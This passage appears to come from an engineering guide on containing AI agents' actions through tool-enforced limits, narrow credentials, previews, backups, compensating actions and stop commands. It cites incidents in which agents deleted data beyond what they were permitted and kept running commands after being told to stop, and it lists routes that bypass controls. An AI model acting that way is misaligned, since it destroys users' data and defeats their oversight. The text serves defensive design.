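| Reversible for a while | Cancel a replacement lamp | Reinstate the order before the stock goes to someone else | Delayed execution |
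| Possible to offset | Pay a refund | Ask the customer to return the money | A hard limit in the tool, and approval above it |
| Permanent | Send an email | Send a correction | A check against the records and a short delay |
| Never needed | Delete orders or change the shop's bank account | Slow or impossible | No tool and no credential |

Whether an action can be undone depends on how the agent performs it as well as on the action itself. At Railway, deleting a volume through the dashboard was reversible for 48 hours, but deleting it through the API was permanent. Reversibility can also change with time. A refund costs nothing to cancel while it is still in a queue, but the money may never be recovered once it reaches the customer's bank.

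The possible loss depends on how often the agent can repeat an action. A limit of $100 per refund still allows a faulty agent to pay out $200,000 on a day with 2,000 requests. If the shop's refunds normally total $60,000 a day, the shop could set a daily limit of $75,000 and a proportionate hourly limit. The payment tool should keep these totals, since the model has access to only one conversation at a time and can't add up refunds across conversations.

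### Why a prompt can't enforce a limit

A line such as "never refund more than $100 without approval" makes a forbidden call less likely, but, like a tool description, it only shifts the model's probabilities, so the call remains possible. A limit in the tool is a comparison that the computer makes on every call, whatever text the model has produced:

```
if amount > 100 and not approved(order, amount):
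    refuse
```

Even a small failure rate adds up. If 50 customers a day ask for more than $100, and the model ignores the instruction in one out of a thousand such cases, the shop will make an unauthorised payment about every 20 days.

PocketOS had also given its agent written rules. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits enforced in the token system and the API. The rule that the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in the version-control program Git but did not mention storage volumes. The agent's "confession" that it had guessed is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, the same way it generates any other text.

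An agent can exceed a verbal permission just as it can ignore a verbal ban. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records this as Davidov's allegation. An operating system that gave the agent write access only to the temporary files would have blocked the deletion.

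Instructions in the prompt are still useful because they reduce the number of calls the tool has to refuse and cover matters no program can check, such as whether an apology admits legal liability. A limit in the tool works only if the agent cannot edit it. For example, a programming agent with write access to its own settings file can raise any limit stored there.

### Narrow credentials and separate environments

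The refund agent's credential should only allow it to create refunds up to the limit. It should expire within hours, and the harness should add it to each request so that it never enters the model's input. Railway's tool server for agents works partly this way. Users sign in through a browser, choose which projects the agent can access, and get short-lived tokens that they don't have to store on disk. A permitted tool can still do harm, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. A safe tool server also would not have restrained an agent that found a more powerful token in another file.

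Teams should therefore search the agent's machine for credentials the agent doesn't need. A test environment that contains a production key is not separate from production. The shop can check the separation by requesting a harmless production record with each credential in the test environment and confirming that every request fails.

The equivalent for files is to let the agent write only to a copy of the folder and make everything else read-only or invisible. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but Antipov notes that on Windows it requires WSL2, a Linux layer that users can install. A container or a separate user account would give similar protection.

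### Previews and approvals

A preview lists what an action would change before the action runs. In the September case, a preview would have listed 55,550 files instead of 7,332. A person could miss a suspicious path in a list that long, but a program could have stopped the script because the number was far too high.

A preview has to show a command's effects instead of its text. Docker describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. On the command line, `~` stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. Someone approving the command from its text might have thought it would remove one stray folder. A preview showing the full path would have revealed the problem.

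Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and displays them as a list of differences. The changes take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard individual changes first. The refund agent could do the same with large claims by preparing the refund, the replacement's cancellation and the email together, so that an employee sees the complete result.

An approval should apply only to the exact action the person saw. If an employee approves $180 for order 4417, the tool should reject $180 for order 4471, and it should ask again if the order has changed since the approval. The confirmation has to come from outside the agent. A `confirmed: true` field in the tool call offers no protection, because the model can fill it in. Crane suggests a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message or email.

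Delayed execution gives people time to notice a mistake without making them approve every action. The payment tool could hold each refund for 30 minutes and notify the customer only after the payment goes out. A delay helps only if a person or an automated check monitors the queue, so an alarm on the hourly refund total should pause all waiting refunds.

### Snapshots, soft deletion and backups

Approval requires people to judge an action before they can see its result. *GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) presents a design for software that runs model-generated actions, and argues that judging the result afterwards is often easier. This approach depends on an undo function and limits on the damage an action can do.

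The simplest way to undo an agent's changes is to restore a snapshot, but this also removes every legitimate change made since. If the agent corrupts ten claims at 11:00 and someone notices at 14:00, restoring the 10:00 snapshot would erase four hours of customers' orders. Keeping a version history for each record avoids this, because the shop can then restore the ten claims and leave the rest alone. Full snapshots suit isolated workspaces, such as a programming agent's copy of a project.

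Soft deletion hides an item and removes it only after a waiting period. It has to cover every way of deleting an item. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the computer vision software company Roboflow, describes a version in which items deleted through the dashboard, the API or the command line can be restored for 30 days. Roboflow has separate permissions for deleting and restoring items. Users can also empty the trash immediately, which bypasses the waiting period, so an agent that may delete items should not be able to empty the trash.

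Backups protect against faults that the other measures miss, provided that the agent's credentials don't allow it to change them. They belong in a separate account that allows new copies but blocks early deletion. The shop also has to keep them for longer than it takes to notice a fault. If it keeps seven daily copies and discovers a corrupted record after ten days, every copy contains the error. A synchronised folder alone isn't a backup because it copies deletions too, which is why Baude needed Dropbox's old versions.

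Someone should restore a backup into an empty environment every few months and time it. Thirty hours after the PocketOS deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data, and customers were arriving at the rental companies to collect cars.

An agent should not improvise a way to undo a harmful action. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the model mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. Developers can write and test the restore procedure in advance. After a harmful action, the harness should suspend the agent's write access and let a person decide whether to run that procedure.

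### A booking whose last step fails

When an action changes another company's systems, the shop can't restore a snapshot, so the team needs a *compensating action*, a second action that offsets the first. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sequences of steps with compensating actions and called these sequences sagas.

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent tries to book a flight, a hotel and a rental car. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but the car is sold out.

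| Step | Result | Compensating action | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight, $240 | Booked | Cancel within 24 hours | $0 |
| 2. Hotel, $180 | Booked | Cancel before the day of arrival | $20 |
| 3. Car, $90 | Sold out | None needed | $0 |

Before each step, the harness saves what it is about to do and how to undo it. When the car booking fails, the harness reads this record backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The customer ends up with no bookings and a $20 fee. Reverse order is usual because later steps often depend on earlier ones. These two bookings are independent, so if the flight's free cancellation were about to expire, the harness should cancel the flight first.

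The cancellation can fail too. If the hotel's system doesn't respond, the harness can repeat the request with the same idempotency key and then pass the case to an employee. If the car request timed out instead of failing, the harness has to check whether the car was booked before it cancels anything. Otherwise the customer could be left with a car in a city they no longer plan to visit.

Booking the car first would have avoided the fee. If the car is sold out for 5% of trips, booking it last costs an average of $1 per trip in hotel fees. An agent should take steps that are likely to fail before those that are hard to undo. Better still, it could place temporary holds on all three bookings and pay only once it has every hold, though not every supplier offers them.

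If the agent has already paid for a non-refundable hotel, cancelling the trip wastes $180, so the harness should instead look for another car company or ask the customer. Many customers would prefer a trip without a car to no trip. The agency should decide whether to ask or cancel before it releases the agent.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It combines compensating actions with stored state and separate agents that validate the plans. Like other sagas, it gives up the database guarantee that nobody sees the intermediate state of a single transaction. In the travel example, the airline may email the customer a confirmation before the harness cancels the flight.

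No one can recall that email once the customer has read it. A correction may clear up the misunderstanding, but it can't restore privacy if the message contained another person's address. Recovering data doesn't restore lost time either. The database was recovered, but Crane had spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Several routes to the same power

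A control on one route to an action can leave another open, as the two ways of deleting a Railway volume showed. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes in 152 of the 157 open-source agents they reviewed. A project might let its agent change files through a dedicated tool, a command line, a browser and an outside tool server. Of those 152 projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation, 70% had a sandbox or similar isolation, and 66% had permission rules.

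These figures probably overstate the protection, since a project counts as having a control even if the control covers only one route. In one project, HexStrike AI, a request could reach the computer's command line without a login. The researchers found 123 projects in which an action checked in interactive use could be reached in another mode, such as an automatic one. They treat these as situations to review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The study examined what the repositories contain and didn't test whether the controls work. The researchers developed their categories during the analysis and didn't measure how often reviewers agreed.

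Dai and colleagues recommend defining controls by the protected action or asset instead of the interface. For the shop, the protected action is paying money, and `issue_refund` is just one way to do it.

| Another route to the money | How it can bypass the limit in `issue_refund` |
|---|---|
| `issue_credit` | It has its own code and may have no limit |
| A command line with the payment key | It calls the payment company directly |
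| The staff website, opened in a browser | The employee's account may have a higher limit |
| The queue of approved refunds | It may pay an amount that changed after approval |
| A second agent | It has its own tools and credentials |

The limit is most reliable at a point that every route has to pass through. The shop could pay refunds from a separate account that holds only enough for one day's refunds. An agent then couldn't pay out more than the balance, even through a route the engineers had overlooked, as long as it has no access to credentials that can refill the account. Store credit doesn't pass through that account, so it needs its own limit.

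To test whether a control covers every route, engineers attempt the same forbidden action, such as a $4,000 refund without approval, through each one. A script can do this without a model, using the agent's real permissions against a test ledger. The ledger must stay unchanged each time. The engineers then remove the control on one route and rerun the test, which should now fail. If it still passes, something else, perhaps an invalid order number, blocked the request, and the test didn't check the control.

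A further check compares the agent's current tools and credentials with the list of tested routes, and fails if any are missing from the list. Without this check, a new tool server could open a route that no test covers.

Tests of safety controls need disposable data and credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what can happen when such a test has access to real files.

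### What the controls cost

If an employee needs two minutes to approve each refund, all 2,000 daily requests would take 67 hours, the work of more than eight people. Requiring approval only for the 5% of refunds above $100 would reduce this to three hours and 20 minutes.

The shop can estimate where to set the threshold. An approval is worth its cost when

amount × error rate × share of errors caught > cost of the review

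At $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. If 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, a wrong refund loses its full amount and employees catch 80% of errors, review saves more than it costs for refunds above $1 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $125. This formula assumes that employees catch the same share of errors however many requests they see, which automation bias makes unlikely. If the share falls to 20%, the threshold rises to $500. Employees can therefore catch more errors in total when they are asked to approve fewer requests.

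Delaying refunds does little harm, since most customers won't mind waiting half an hour. Delays are a greater burden on a programming agent that runs hundreds of commands, so it should work freely in a disposable copy and wait only before its changes leave that copy. A delay can also be dangerous, as when someone accidentally publishes a file of passwords and the team needs to remove it at once. An employee should therefore have a separate way to skip the waiting period.

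### Stopping at a safe point

Stopping an agent seems like the safest response to trouble, but a stop halfway through a task can do harm. The travel agent might stop after booking the flight and hotel, leaving the customer to pay for a trip nobody is arranging. A safe stopping state has to meet several conditions:

- The agent and the programs it started can make no further changes.
- The harness knows the outcome of every request, or has recorded it as unknown and scheduled a check.
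- Each task with several steps is complete, undone or assigned to a named employee.
- Temporary holds and locks have expired or have an expiry time.
- Customers who are waiting for an answer have received an accurate message.

The shop needs two stop commands because it can't always meet these conditions quickly. A normal stop accepts no new tasks and lets the harness finish or undo the current ones. An emergency stop cuts off all write access immediately and leaves employees to sort out the unfinished work. The emergency stop is right when the agent is paying strangers, since each further step may add to the loss.

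Neither command should be a message to the model. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. After a stop, the harness should refuse tool calls, end any running scripts, cancel queued retries and revoke the agent's credentials. Ending only the model's turn would not have helped in the September case, because a script was doing the deleting.

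People also react too slowly to stop many faults. The script deleted about 540 files per second. Baude wasn't at the computer, but even a developer who reacted within ten seconds would have lost thousands of files. The harness also needs automatic stops, such as a limit on deletions per task.

To test the stop command, engineers give it at every point in a task, using a scripted model that ignores it and keeps requesting tools. For the travel booking, a normal stop with a policy of cancelling incomplete trips should have these results:

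| When the stop arrives | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Before the flight request | No bookings |
| While the flight request is waiting for a reply | The harness looks up the result and cancels the flight if it exists |
| After the hotel booking | The harness cancels both bookings, and the record shows a $20 fee |
| While the hotel cancellation is failing | An employee has the case, with the booking number and deadline |
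| After the car booking | All three bookings remain, and the customer gets a confirmation |

The engineers repeat the test with the emergency stop and measure the time between the command and the last change in any outside system. They then restart the harness to check that the queue does not resume the stopped work on its own. Finally, they approve a refund that was waiting when the stop arrived. The payment should not go out until a person has restarted the agent.
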